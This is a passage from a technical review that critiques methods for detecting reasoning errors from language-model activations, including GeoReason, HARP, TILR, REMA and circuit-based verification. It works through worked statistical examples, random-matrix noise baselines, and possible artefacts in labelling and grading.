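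$$M_\alpha = (\mu_1-\mu_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top + C_1 - \alpha C_0$$

where $\mu_1$ and $C_1$ are the mean and covariance of first-error steps, and $\mu_0$ and $C_0$ are those of correct steps. Steps after the first error count towards $\mu_1$ and $C_1$ with a weight of 0.25. The top 16 eigenvectors, with $\alpha = 1$, form the subspace.

The first term was added to the original method. Abid and colleagues stress that contrastive PCA is not designed to tell the two datasets apart, and it ignores any difference between their means. If first-error steps in the example also shifted by 2 along the error axis, the new term would add 4 to that axis's score, and GeoReason would select that axis at $\alpha = 1$.

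Alvarez and Baheri prove that for $\alpha = 1$ this projection maximises how much larger the average squared distance to a random correct step is for first-error steps than for correct ones. But the direction with the largest difference is not always the best detector. Without the shift, the topic axis has the largest difference at $\alpha = 1$, although distance along it would give an AUROC of only 0.54 for normally distributed steps, compared with 0.61 along the error axis.

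A small neural network, the teacher, then scores each step from its position in the subspace and from measures of how far, how fast and how abruptly the trace moves there. The teacher requires correctness labels for the trace it is scoring, because $\bar h_0$ and $\sigma_0$ depend on them. Alvarez and Baheri therefore present the teacher as a test of whether the signal exists, and train a second network, the student, to reproduce the teacher's scores from the raw activations without labels.

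The table gives the AUROC for single steps on two sets of annotated maths solutions (ProcessBench and PRM800K) and two sets of factual errors (HaluEval and TruthfulQA):

| Detector | ProcessBench | PRM800K | HaluEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, with labels | 0.910 | 0.985 | 0.940 | 0.960 |
| Student, without labels | 0.750 | 0.998 | 0.884 | 0.965 |
| Linear probe | 0.678 | 0.913 | 0.786 | 0.900 |
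| Attention-based score | 0.619 | 0.480 | 0.557 | 0.698 |
| Token entropy | 0.571 | 0.545 | 0.508 | 0.644 |

Finding the first wrong step is harder. On ProcessBench, the teacher found it in 68.7% of cases and the student in 34.4%. The student did worse than token entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token, which scored 46.3%, although the paper's abstract suggests that the student beat every baseline.

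#### How the labels can create a signal

The teacher's scores are weak evidence for an error subspace, because its normalisation can separate correct steps from wrong ones even if errors don't affect the activations. Suppose all steps of a trace vary independently around the same mean, with variance $\sigma^2$ per coordinate, whether or not they are labelled wrong. Each of the $n$ correct steps is included in the average $\bar h_0$, so its expected squared distance from $\bar h_0$ is only $(1-1/n)\sigma^2$ per coordinate. A wrong step is not included, so its expected squared distance is $(1+1/n)\sigma^2$.

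With three correct steps, the second figure is twice the first. If the variation is normally distributed and equal in all 16 directions, distance alone would give an AUROC of about 0.91, even with no signal of error. With ten correct steps, it would still give about 0.65. Many traces in ProcessBench are short enough for this to matter, since solutions to its GSM8K problems average about five steps. With one correct step, $\sigma_0$ is zero, and dividing by $\varepsilon$ makes the distance for every later step enormous.

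The artefact also affects the subspace. If every trace had three correct steps, $C_1$ would equal $2C_0$, so $C_1 - C_0$ would equal $C_0$. Its top eigenvectors are the directions of greatest ordinary variation, which the method is supposed to suppress. Researchers could check for this by taking solutions without errors, labelling everything after a random step as wrong and running the same procedure. Alvarez and Baheri do not report this control.

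#### Without labels

The student is not given $\bar h_0$ or $\sigma_0$, so it cannot use this artefact directly. However, it reads full-width activations rather than the 16-dimensional subspace, across the whole trace and in both directions, so its success does not show that the signal is low-dimensional. It can also use a step's position, which correlates with the labels.

The student also fails on unfamiliar models. When Alvarez and Baheri trained it on one of three models (from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families), its AUROC was about 0.94 on that model and between 0.33 and 0.59 on the others. The teacher's stayed between 0.90 and 0.92 throughout. Alvarez and Baheri take this as a sign that the teacher captures something intrinsic to errors, but the normalisation gives correct steps the same centre and overall spread in every model, so a difference in distance would transfer to other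 models whether it came from error or from the artefact.

The artefact is probably not the whole explanation, because it should also largely persist when the dataset changes. When the teacher was trained on the other three datasets, its AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.59 on ProcessBench, but only from 0.96 to 0.91 on TruthfulQA, where the student scored 0.51.

### HARP

Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *HARP*, find a subspace without comparing correct and incorrect answers at all. They decompose the unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary:

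$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_d$$

The $v_i$ are perpendicular directions in the residual stream, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ measures how strongly the matrix amplifies each of them. If the singular values are 10, 5 and 0.1, a step of length 1 along the third direction changes the logits by a vector of length 0.1. HARP keeps the directions with the smallest singular values, and Hu and colleagues call the span of these directions the reasoning subspace. They argue that information there cannot be about the next word, so it must belong to the model's internal reasoning.

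In theory, the subspace contains only directions with a singular value of zero. Real models rarely have any, so Hu and colleagues use the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values, about 205 of the 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. They tested subspaces of 32 to 1,024 dimensions, and detection was best at 256, which is a small fraction of the full width but many more than a few dimensions.

Unlike the subspace, the detector needs labels. It is a neural network with a hidden layer of 1,024 units that scores the projection of every token, and the highest score becomes the score for the whole answer. On four sets of short questions, its AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.93 for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen on TriviaQA, it reached 0.928, compared with 0.853 for the best baseline. None of the six baselines learns from labelled answers, so part of the detector's advantage may come from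 the labels.

The detector could also score well on the test set by recognising hard questions. Hu and colleagues train it only on questions that the model answers correctly at least once in several attempts. They test it on the rest of these questions and on all the questions where every attempt failed. Many of the wrong answers in the test therefore come from questions that the model cannot answer, while nearly all the correct ones come from questions it can.

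A comparison with other projections better supports the choice of directions. For Qwen on NQ Open, a set of search-engine questions, the AUROC was 0.840 with HARP's directions, 0.676 with random directions from the same decomposition, and 0.629 with an equal number of raw features. The bottom directions therefore seem unusually informative for their number. Hu and colleagues did not train the same detector on the full activation, so it is unclear whether discarding the other 95% helps.

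#### Whether it is a reasoning subspace

None of the four datasets requires a long chain of reasoning, so these results could not establish that the subspace encodes reasoning. The subspace's name depends on the argument that whatever does not affect the next token must be reasoning. To support the premise that the subspace does not affect the next token, Hu and colleagues remove it and show that the model's original token stays near the top of the ranking.

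However, a token can keep its rank while its probability changes considerably. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) took ten models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and replaced the component of the final state in the bottom 5% of singular directions with its average. This moved the logits less than random changes of equal length did, but changed the predicted probabilities several times more on average.

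A prediction depends mostly on small differences between a few plausible tokens. If "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of 50%, raising one logit by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 changes the split to 73% and 27%. The same change to two implausible tokens would have almost no effect. Xu found that the bottom directions account for a large share of the difference between the leading candidates. Xu's decomposition differs slightly from HARP's because it includes the model's final normalisation weights, but the result undermines the claim that these directions have little to do with the next word.

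Other research links the same part of the residual stream to different functions. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) had already defined the bottom 5% as a "dark" subspace. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) shuffled the dark components between token positions in four consecutive layers of Qwen3-8B. When a passage contradicted a fact the model had learned, shuffling reduced the share of cases in which the model preferred the passage's answer from 88% to 22%. On factual questions without a passage, accuracy fell by at most two points. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, preference for the passage's answer fell less, from 83% to 65%. In these experiments, the subspace's function was closer to using the context than to reasoning in general.

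HARP could also be measuring the model's confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that write almost exclusively to directions the unembedding maps to nearly zero. These neurons can still affect the output because the model rescales the whole residual stream before unembedding it. If the rest of the stream has length 5 and the neurons add a perpendicular component of length 12, the total length becomes 13, and rescaling to a fixed length shrinks every gap between logits to 5/13 of its size. With only two candidate tokens, a gap of 2 becomes 0.77, and the probability of the more likely token falls from 88% to 68%. A detector that used the size of this component would be measuring uncertainty, which often accompanies error but is not the same as error.

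The name is therefore unjustified. HARP assumes that errors leave traces in directions the unembedding amplifies weakly. It computes the same subspace for a given model regardless of the data or labels, so the subspace can't overfit a small dataset. But if an error appears only in strongly amplified directions, for instance because the model confidently prefers a wrong digit, the projection discards it.

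### TILR

Malarkkan, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning Does Not Lack Signal, It Lacks Invariance*, study models trained with Coconut, a method in which the model feeds its internal state back in as input instead of writing out its reasoning. Their main model is a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. They compare a late training checkpoint with an early, less accurate one. Both receive the same state, and the difference between their outputs is

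$$d_t = h_t^{\text{good}} - h_t^{\text{bad}}$$

An earlier method adds a multiple of this whole vector to the model's state, whereas TILR first restricts the vector to a subspace. To find the subspace, Malarkkan and colleagues collect 600 such differences, from three reasoning steps on each of 200 questions, and apply the same uncentred decomposition that MAGS applies to per-problem differences. They keep enough directions to account for 90% of the total squared length. The calculation uses no correctness labels.

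If $\Pi$ is the projection onto this subspace and $\tilde h_t$ is the state before correction, the update is

$$h_t = \tilde h_t + \eta_t\,\Pi d_t, \qquad \eta_t = \min(\eta\,\gamma_t^2,\,1), \qquad \gamma_t = \frac{\lVert\Pi d_t\rVert}{\lVert d_t\rVert}$$

Suppose the subspace is the first axis and $d_t = (3, 4, 0)$. The projection keeps (3, 0, 0), so $\gamma_t = 3/5 = 0.6$. With $\eta = 1$, the method adds 0.36 × (3, 0, 0) = (1.08, 0, 0), whereas the earlier method would add all of (3, 4, 0). The correction gets smaller as the difference becomes less similar to those in the calibration set.

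Malarkkan and colleagues argue that ordinary PCA on the states themselves would mostly capture wording and style. Taking differences removes whatever both checkpoints represent in the same way, but the resulting subspace is not always distinct from ordinary variation. Its alignment with the main directions of the input states (where 1 is complete alignment) was 0.34 on the word problems of SVAMP and 0.78 on GSM8K. The number of directions in the subspace also varied, from 38 to 171 out of 768. An earlier version of the paper, *Invariant Reasoning Directions in Latent Trajectories of Language Models*, described a "highly concentrated low-rank structure". The revised version reports a few strong directions followed by a long tail whose length depends on the task.

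Accuracy improved on all six benchmarks, but mostly by small amounts. On GSM8K it rose from 26.6% without correction to 27.7%, with a standard error of 1.2 points. A separate test on GSM8K replaced the subspace with others:

| Correction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.256 |
| Whole difference, without projection or gate | 0.269 |
| Learned subspace | 0.277 |
| Everything outside the learned subspace | 0.267 |
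| Main directions of the input states, same rank | 0.234 |
| Random directions, same rank | 0.231 |

The standard errors are between 0.010 and 0.014. The learned subspace clearly beat random directions, a control missing for MAGS. It also beat the main directions of the inputs, so the two are not interchangeable even though they are aligned. But the directions that TILR discards as unstable did almost as well as those it keeps. In a wider test, the discarded directions did worse on five of six datasets, which suggests that the learned subspace has some advantage, but not that it contains all the useful information.

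The gains in consistency are larger. On average, TILR gave the same answer to different phrasings of a question about 11% more often than the earlier method. Smaller corrections would produce some of this effect by themselves, because they limit how far different phrasings can push the model in different directions. They cannot explain all of it, since TILR also raised agreement on GSM8K from 0.61 to 0.68 compared with the uncorrected model in a test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

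TILR assumes that a checkpoint with higher accuracy differs from a weaker one mainly in the quality of its reasoning. Training also changes a model's confidence and answer format, and the decomposition would capture those changes even on questions that both checkpoints answer correctly. If both checkpoints make the same mistake, such as reading "fewer" as "more", the difference between them may contain nothing to correct it. Malarkkan and colleagues acknowledge that TILR may then make the mistake more repeatable.

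## Testing whether the structure is low-dimensional and flat

MAGS, GeoReason and HARP each work in a small subspace whose size the researchers chose. TILR comes closer to measuring a size, but it examines differences between two checkpoints rather than between correct and incorrect traces. Finding out how many directions errors occupy requires separate tests.

Three quantities are easy to confuse. The rank of the differences is the number of directions needed to span the difference vectors of many problems. The dimension of the states is the number of independent ways the activations vary, whether or not the reasoning is correct. A classifier's dimension is the number of directions it needs to tell incorrect traces from correct ones. Only the rank of the differences bears directly on whether an error subspace exists.

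If correct activations vary freely in all 128 coordinates of a head and every error adds the same vector, the states have dimension 128 but the differences between incorrect and correct states have rank one. The differences can also span more dimensions than are needed to locate the states. Suppose each state is a point on a circle of radius 1 and an error turns it by 90 degrees. An error then moves the state at 0 degrees from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a difference of (−1, 1). The difference is (−1, −1) for the state at 90 degrees and (1, −1) for the state at 180 degrees. The angle alone locates every state, and the error is always the same turn, but the differences span the plane and average to zero around the circle.

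A curve that winds through 128 dimensions can also produce difference vectors of rank 128. Errors along such a curve are low-dimensional but not flat, so no small set of fixed directions contains them. The number of directions a classifier needs can differ from both the intrinsic dimension of the errors and the rank of the differences. In the earlier example of a thousand kinds of error, a probe needs only one direction, although the differences have rank 1,000.

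### How much structure noise produces

Any set of difference vectors has leading directions, even if the vectors are pure noise. Suppose a researcher has $N$ difference vectors with $d$ coordinates each, and every coordinate is independent noise with variance 1. No direction is special, but a singular value decomposition finds the directions in which this particular sample happens to vary most. By a standard result in random matrix theory, the Marchenko–Pastur law, the largest eigenvalue of $D^\top D/N$ is near

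$$\lambda_{\max} \approx \left(1+\sqrt{d/N}\right)^2$$

when $N$ and $d$ are large. For 200 vectors in 128 dimensions this is $(1 + 0.8)^2 = 3.24$, while the average eigenvalue is 1. Four leading directions can therefore hold up to about 4 × 3.24/128, or 10%, of the variance with no signal at all. Four directions chosen in advance would hold 3%. The smallest eigenvalue is near $(1-0.8)^2 = 0.04$, so the values fall by a factor of about 80 from first to last, and a plot of them can look like a few strong directions followed by a tail.

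| Noise vectors | Coordinates | Largest eigenvalue relative to the average | Approximate ceiling for four directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 128 | 12.5 | 39% |
| 50 | 128 | 6.8 | 21% |
| 200 | 128 | 3.2 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 128 | 1.8 | 6% |
| 200 | 4,096 | 30.5 | 3% |

TILR passes this benchmark. It has 600 vectors with 768 coordinates each. If they were pure noise, it would take about 340 directions to cover 90% of their squared length, but Malarkkan and colleagues needed only between 38 and 171.

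But the benchmark is easy to beat, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If 4 of 128 coordinates each have 20 times the variance of each of the others, those four account for 80/204, or 39%, of the total variance even if errors have no effect. The control suggested for MAGS, the differences between pairs of correct traces, is therefore a fairer benchmark.

A small share of variance is not evidence against an error direction either. Suppose every difference vector contains the same shift, with squared length $s$, plus noise of variance 1 per coordinate. The shift produces an eigenvalue above the noise only if $s > \sqrt{d/N}$, and that eigenvalue is then near

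$$(1+s)\left(1+\frac{d/N}{s}\right)$$

With 200 vectors, 128 coordinates and $s = 2$, this is 3.96, which is above 3.24. The shift is the same in every problem, but it makes up only 2/130, or about 1.5%, of the average squared length.

With $s = 0.5$, the decomposition would miss the shift, but the plain average of the 200 vectors would partly recover it, with a cosine of about 0.66 to the true direction. The difference of means is therefore more sensitive if all errors share one weak shift.

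### Tests of rank

Shuffling the labels within each problem many times shows how large the singular values would be by chance, while preserving the uneven variation of real activations. If only the first three real singular values exceed nearly all of their shuffled counterparts, the data support about three directions.

This test is conservative because a random split rarely balances correct and incorrect traces exactly, so the shuffled difference vectors keep some of the error shift. With four correct and four incorrect traces per problem, they keep on average one seventh of its squared length. The test doesn't work with only one trace of each kind, as in the MAGS steering experiments, which would have to use pairs of correct traces instead. Shuffling also can't rule out trace length or any other property that accompanies error, because it breaks the labels' link to error and to those properties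 at the same time.

A second test measures how well the directions cover problems that played no part in finding them. If $B_k$ holds the first $k$ directions from the training problems, their coverage of the held-out difference vectors is

$$R(k) = \frac{\sum_i \lVert B_k\delta_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert\delta_i\rVert^2}$$

For the 200 noise vectors, four directions cover nearly 10% of the training set but only 4/128, or 3%, of new vectors. If errors occupy three directions, $R(k)$ rises quickly up to $k = 3$ and slowly after that. If each new kind of problem produces a different kind of error, $R(k)$ keeps rising.

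Researchers can also plot how well a probe detects errors on held-out problems against the number of directions $k$ it uses, but this measures the classifier's dimension, not the rank of the structure. A stricter test removes the $k$ directions from the activations and trains a new probe on what remains. If the new probe still detects errors on held-out problems, the $k$ directions did not contain all the information about errors.

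A third approach is to split the problems into two halves, estimate a subspace from each, and compare them. If the rows of $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the two sets of directions, the overlap

$$\frac{1}{k}\lVert B_1B_2^\top\rVert_F^2$$

is the sum of the squared dot products between the two sets, divided by $k$. It is 1 for identical subspaces and averages $k/d$ for random ones. If one half gives the first and second axes and the other gives the first and third, the overlap is 0.5.

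Even a real direction may replicate poorly. In the example with $s = 2$, each half has 100 vectors, and the two estimates of the shift overlap by only about 0.17, compared with 0.008 by chance. A high overlap can also be misleading, because the main directions of ordinary variation replicate almost perfectly. The overlap therefore has to be compared with the overlap between pairs of correct traces.

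A more practical test is whether the fitted subspace works better than random subspaces of equal rank, the control that Malarkkan and colleagues ran for steering. The comparison is fairest when the random subspaces also carry as much variance as the fitted one. Four random directions in a 128-dimensional space usually carry little variance, so removing them hardly changes the activations. The fitted directions could then do better merely because removing them changes the activations more.

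### Distance from correct states

In *REMA*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe correct reasoning as a low-dimensional "manifold", a surface that may be curved, and errors as departures from it. They run models on questions from seven datasets and average the residual stream over all the tokens generated in each answer, which gives one point per answer at each layer. Three datasets are text-only (GSM8K, MATH and GPQA's graduate-level science questions) and four involve images.

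They measure the dimension of the states with an estimator that uses only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points fill a $D$-dimensional region evenly, the share of points with a ratio $r_2/r_1$ above $\mu$ is

$$\mu^{-D}$$

In two dimensions, the median ratio is 1.41. If the median is only 1.07, the dimension is about $\ln 2/\ln 1.07 \approx 10$. This number, called the intrinsic dimension, counts the local degrees of freedom, so it is the same for a flat sheet and a crumpled one.

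The estimated intrinsic dimension was far lower than the width of the residual stream for both correct and incorrect answers, which Li, Deng and colleagues take as strong evidence of low-dimensional structure. But the width is the wrong baseline for small samples. For 100 points of independent normal noise in 4,096 dimensions, the nearest neighbour is on average about 0.36% closer than the second-nearest, so the estimate would be roughly 280, not 4,096. Some samples in the study are this small. Qwen3-4B, for example, had only 87 correct answers on MATH. An estimate of 10 or 20 would still be far below the noise level, but it would describe each group of answers separately and would not measure the rank of the differences between them.

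#### The deviation of incorrect answers

Li, Deng and colleagues compute the average distance from each incorrect answer to its five nearest correct ones and compare it with the same average for correct answers. For Qwen3-4B on GPQA, the average is 37.31 for incorrect answers and 29.40 for correct ones, a relative deviation of 0.27. Across 27 combinations of model and task, the deviation ranges from 0.21 to 0.73. It is at most 0.41 on the text datasets, and the largest values come from questions about images.

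As with the squared score in MAGS, a greater distance does not imply a common direction. A spread about 1.5 times as wide around the same centre would also make typical distances about 27% greater. The correct and incorrect answers come from different questions, so the distance may reflect differences between hard and easy questions.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the number of neighbours. For Qwen3-4B on GPQA, the distances in the last layer give these ratios:

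| Neighbours | Incorrect distance divided by correct distance | $n/(n-1)$ for $n$ neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.267 | 1.250 |
| 10 | 1.114 | 1.111 |
| 15 | 1.072 | 1.071 |
| 20 | 1.052 | 1.053 |

The right-hand column is roughly what would appear if there were no real gap but the software counted each correct state as its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero. With five neighbours, one of the five distances would be zero, making the average for correct states a fifth too low. Li, Deng and colleagues write that they exclude each state from its own neighbours, so there may be another explanation, but the match is close enough to take the possibility seriously. Correcting for such a mistake would put the deviations on text between about −0.03 and 0.13. The largest deviation on images would still be about 0.38, so the mistake could not explain all the deviations.

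These ratios assume that the column headings in the paper's table are swapped. As printed, the table shows larger distances for correct answers, but the averages over layers match the main results only if the headings are swapped. A second table, on sample size, has the same problem. Li, Deng and colleagues interpret that table as printed and suggest that errors may "collapse" into a more compact region.

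#### What the grading counted as an error

Li, Deng and colleagues count an answer as correct only if the model's final text matches the reference exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. By this standard, Qwen3-4B solves 22.3% of GSM8K, whereas results in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* imply that the Qwen3-4B model tested there solves about 93%. *REMA* reports 12.2% for Llama 3.2 11B, while *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.8% for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B.

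The versions and settings differ, but hardly by enough to explain such gaps. Many answers probably failed because of their format, for example "The answer is 42" where the reference has "42". If Qwen3-4B really solved 93% of the problems, about nine in ten of its supposed errors would be correct solutions. The measured deviation would then mostly separate terse answers from wordy ones. The paper acknowledges that exact matching may count nearly correct reasoning as wrong, but does not estimate how often this happens.

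Grading is less of a problem on SNLI-VE, where the model only decides whether a sentence fits an image. Scores there range from 77% to 98%, and deviations from 0.45 to 0.59. These results are better evidence that incorrect answers lie further out, though the task involves little multi-step reasoning.

Deviation and accuracy have a rank correlation of 0.598, so deviation tends to be larger on tasks where the models do better. Li, Deng and colleagues describe this correlation as negative and conclude that errors deviate more on difficult tasks, but a positive correlation implies the opposite. Mislabelled answers might also explain this pattern. If most "errors" on the text datasets are correct solutions in the wrong format, they should lie close to the other correct solutions.

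#### Curved classifiers

Li, Deng and colleagues also train a support vector machine at each layer to separate correct from incorrect answers. Its radial kernel compares a new point with the training points by distance, so it can draw a curved boundary. They report accuracy far above chance and sometimes close to perfect. But they do not train a linear classifier on the same points, so the result does not show whether the boundary needs to be curved.

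The accuracy also needs a baseline: on MATH, a classifier that called every answer from Qwen3-4B incorrect would be right 82.6% of the time.

### Low dimension in strong and weak models

Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, studied the dimension of the states without using correctness labels. They gave general-knowledge questions to models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and recorded the residual stream at the newest token at each generation step. Each response thus traces a path of points in every layer. The intrinsic dimension of these paths fell with depth, often to below ten.

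The models with the lowest dimension were not consistently the best at reasoning, and some did worse than models with less compressed paths. Ma and colleagues conclude that low dimension is necessary for sound reasoning but not sufficient. A path that barely moves has few degrees of freedom and contains almost no information. They therefore add a measure of spread, which they call information volume:

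$$V = \frac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \frac{d}{T}ZZ^\top\right)$$

The columns of $Z$ are the $T$ states on the path after subtracting their mean, and $d$ is the width of the layer. If all the states are the same, $V$ is zero. Their overall score is

$$\mathcal{H} = \log(D_{\text{world}})\,\frac{V}{e^{0.1\,D_{\text{stim}}}}$$

where $D_{\text{stim}}$ is the dimension of the paths and $D_{\text{world}}$ that of the model's token codes. Raising $D_{\text{stim}}$ from 5 to 10 with the rest unchanged would multiply the score by 0.61. Across models, the score has a rank correlation above 0.9 with results on several reasoning benchmarks.

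Model size could explain much of that correlation, because $V$ includes the width $d$, $D_{\text{world}}$ is close to $d$, and wider models usually reason better. Ma and colleagues compare the full score with its components, but not with model size alone.

One of their controls, shuffling the order of the tokens on each path, also cannot work as described. The dimension and $V$ depend only on which points are on the path, so shuffling cannot change either, yet they report that their controls did not reproduce the compact structure.

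The study compares different models rather than correct and incorrect traces from one model, so it provides no direct evidence about errors. It does undermine one inference from *REMA*, because if weak models also produce low-dimensional states, finding such states does not indicate sound reasoning.

*Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) uses the same term in yet another sense, for the number of parameters a model needs to adjust to learn from a set of worked solutions. Replacing half of the solutions with ones that led to wrong answers raised this number more than 500-fold for short solutions and about 125-fold for solutions in another style. The paper attributes the increase to incorrect solutions lacking a consistent pattern that a model can learn compactly. This is consistent with errors being a mixed collection, but the paper measures how many parameters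 a model needs to learn bad solutions, not how many directions its own errors shift its activations in.

### Paths through the layers

Some researchers look for a sign of error in how activations change, not in where they are. In *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026), the input to the detector is the change that each layer makes to the residual stream at each token:

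$$d_{t,l} = h_{t,l+1} - h_{t,l}$$

The method arranges these changes in one sequence, layer by layer within each token. An LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory, then predicts whether the text is correct. Damirchi and colleagues first tried simpler summaries, such as the size of the changes and how sharply the path turns, but none worked consistently across models and datasets.

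They compared the LSTM with a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, training both on each of eight question sets in turn. On new questions from the same set, the LSTM was more accurate in five of the eight cases. Its average accuracy on the other sets was higher in all eight cases, by a mean of 5.7 percentage points. After training on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the LSTM averaged 79.3% on the other sets and the probe averaged 70.5%.

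The LSTM usually beats a linear probe, but it reads every layer and has 4.8 million parameters, while the probe reads only one layer. When Damirchi and colleagues restricted the LSTM to the middle layer, its average on other datasets fell to 70.4%, almost the same as the probe's. After training on ARC-Easy, the restricted LSTM scored 70.8% and the probe 71.0%. With only one layer, the nonlinear detector transferred no better than the linear one, so the LSTM's advantage seems to come from combining layers rather than from a curved boundary within a layer.

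The order of the changes matters to some extent. A network that processed each change separately and averaged the results reached 73.2% on other datasets after training on ARC-Challenge. The benefit of using changes instead of the activations themselves is less clear. On other datasets, an LSTM on the raw activations did better than the model using changes after training on ARC-Challenge (83.6%), about as well after ARC-Easy, and worse after OpenBookQA (69.9% against 76.8%).

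All of these tests use answer options from existing question sets, most of which are multiple-choice. The model reads a question with one candidate answer and does not write its own solution. Damirchi and colleagues leave errors in reasoning the model generates itself to future work.

### Rates of change

*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics* uses traces that the models wrote themselves. Its score, StALT, needs no training. For each new token, StALT measures how far the residual stream in each layer has moved since the previous token, then takes a weighted average over layers. Layers that change the current token's state most get the most weight.

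Suppose two layers change the state of the current token by 5 and 3. The formula, with its usual setting, gives them weights of $e^5/(e^5+e^3) \approx 0.88$ and 0.12. If the states in those layers have moved by 10 and 4 since the previous token, the token's score is 0.88 × 10 + 0.12 × 4 ≈ 9.3. StALT is the average of the token scores over the whole trace. In the Qwen3 models, correct traces tend to have higher StALT.

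The score depends only on the lengths of the changes in activations, not their directions. It could therefore detect errors that share no direction, but detecting them this way would not show that they lack a shared direction.

The paper does not compare StALT with a trained linear probe. For Qwen3-4B, trace length, a much simpler measure, does about as well when shorter traces are treated as more likely to be correct. StALT's AUROC is 0.84 on GSM8K and 0.69 on MATH-500, compared with 0.83 and 0.71 for length. StALT is still predictive among traces of similar length, however. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no separate thinking mode, StALT's AUROC on MATH-500 is only 0.56, compared with 0.79 for length.

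The change in direction from token to token is informative, although the paper concludes that the signal lies mainly in the size of the movement, not its direction. It bases this conclusion on a version that uses the cosine between successive states, which scored far below StALT, with an AUROC of 0.17 for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. But a cosine is high when the state changes little, so one would expect the ranking to be reversed. Reversing it gives an AUROC of 0.83, practically the same as StALT's. On MATH-500, the reversed cosine gives 0.64, a little below StALT's 0.69. These results are not evidence for a fixed error direction.

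### Graphs of the computation

Zhao and colleagues' method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), departs furthest from the idea of a fixed subspace. They replace each feed-forward block of Llama 3.1 8B with a transcoder, a network that imitates the block using 131,072 features, of which only 128 are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as multiplication. For each reasoning step, they build a graph of which tokens and features influenced the model's next-token prediction. They then give a classifier summary statistics of the graph, such as the number of active features, the strength of their influence and how densely they connect.

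Zhao and colleagues tested this on steps from Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K. They discarded all steps after the first error, so that no label depended on how to judge a valid step with a wrong input. Their baselines included a linear probe and a small neural network, both applied to the average activation over the step. The AUROCs were:

| Classifier and input | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
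|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, activations | 0.529 | 0.542 | 0.559 |
| Small neural network, activations | 0.536 | 0.544 | 0.560 |
| Logistic regression, graph statistics | 0.764 | 0.895 | 0.738 |
| Boosted decision trees (CRV), graph statistics | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |

CRV clearly beats the linear probe on the same steps. Most of its advantage comes from the graph statistics, since plain logistic regression on them does better than the decision trees on two of the three datasets. A weighted sum of these statistics therefore separates errors about as well as a more flexible classifier does. But the statistics are complicated functions of the activations, so this result does not imply that errors occupy a flat subspace of the activations.

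The linear probe was also unusually weak. On the Boolean and GSM8K data, its best layer was the embedding layer, where the average activation reflects only which tokens the step contains. Only about 250 Boolean steps and 580 GSM8K steps were wrong, far fewer than the 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a probe can easily miss a signal that is there. Sun and colleagues' detectors read the activation at the equals sign and exceeded 90% accuracy on addition, which suggests that a better probe would narrow the gap.

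Zhao and colleagues also plotted the graph statistics along their first two principal components. Incorrect steps formed a dense group inside the wider cloud of correct ones, while some regions contained only correct steps. The researchers describe many errors as near misses. In *REMA*, by contrast, errors lie outside the region of correct states. The two studies measure different things, so both could be right, but neither result shows errors simply shifted along a common direction.

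Two examples from Zhao and colleagues suggest why a single direction might not be enough. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7. Setting one multiplication feature to zero corrected the answer to 147. Given −(5 + (4 × 9)), the model subtracted 41 from −1 and got −42. Strengthening a multiplication feature corrected the answer to −41. The first error therefore involved too much multiplication-feature activity and the second too little. If the two features lie along similar directions, the difference vectors would point in opposite directions and cancel in an average, although an uncentred decomposition could still find the line they share. Zhao and colleagues chose both examples as demonstrations, so it is unclear how common such opposite errors are.

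## Where in the network and when in the trace the signal appears

A reasoning error can have a location in depth (particular layers or heads) and a location in time (a particular step of the trace), and the two require different tests. Researchers can test for the first by training a probe at every layer on only the last token, and for the second by probing one layer at every step.

### Depth in the network

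Researchers usually test depth by training a separate probe on the residual stream at each layer and finding the layer with the highest AUROC. The signal is easiest to read at that layer, but it may have arisen many layers earlier, because whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

Suppose a head in layer 12 adds 2 along some direction whenever the trace contains an error, and no other part of the model responds to errors. Unrelated variation along that direction has a standard deviation of 4 at layer 12, and later layers reduce it to 2 by layer 24. If projections onto the direction are normally distributed, the AUROC is $\Phi(2/(4\sqrt2)) \approx 0.64$ at layer 12 and $\Phi(2/(2\sqrt2)) \approx 0.76$ at layer 24, so it peaks twelve layers after the head that adds the signal.

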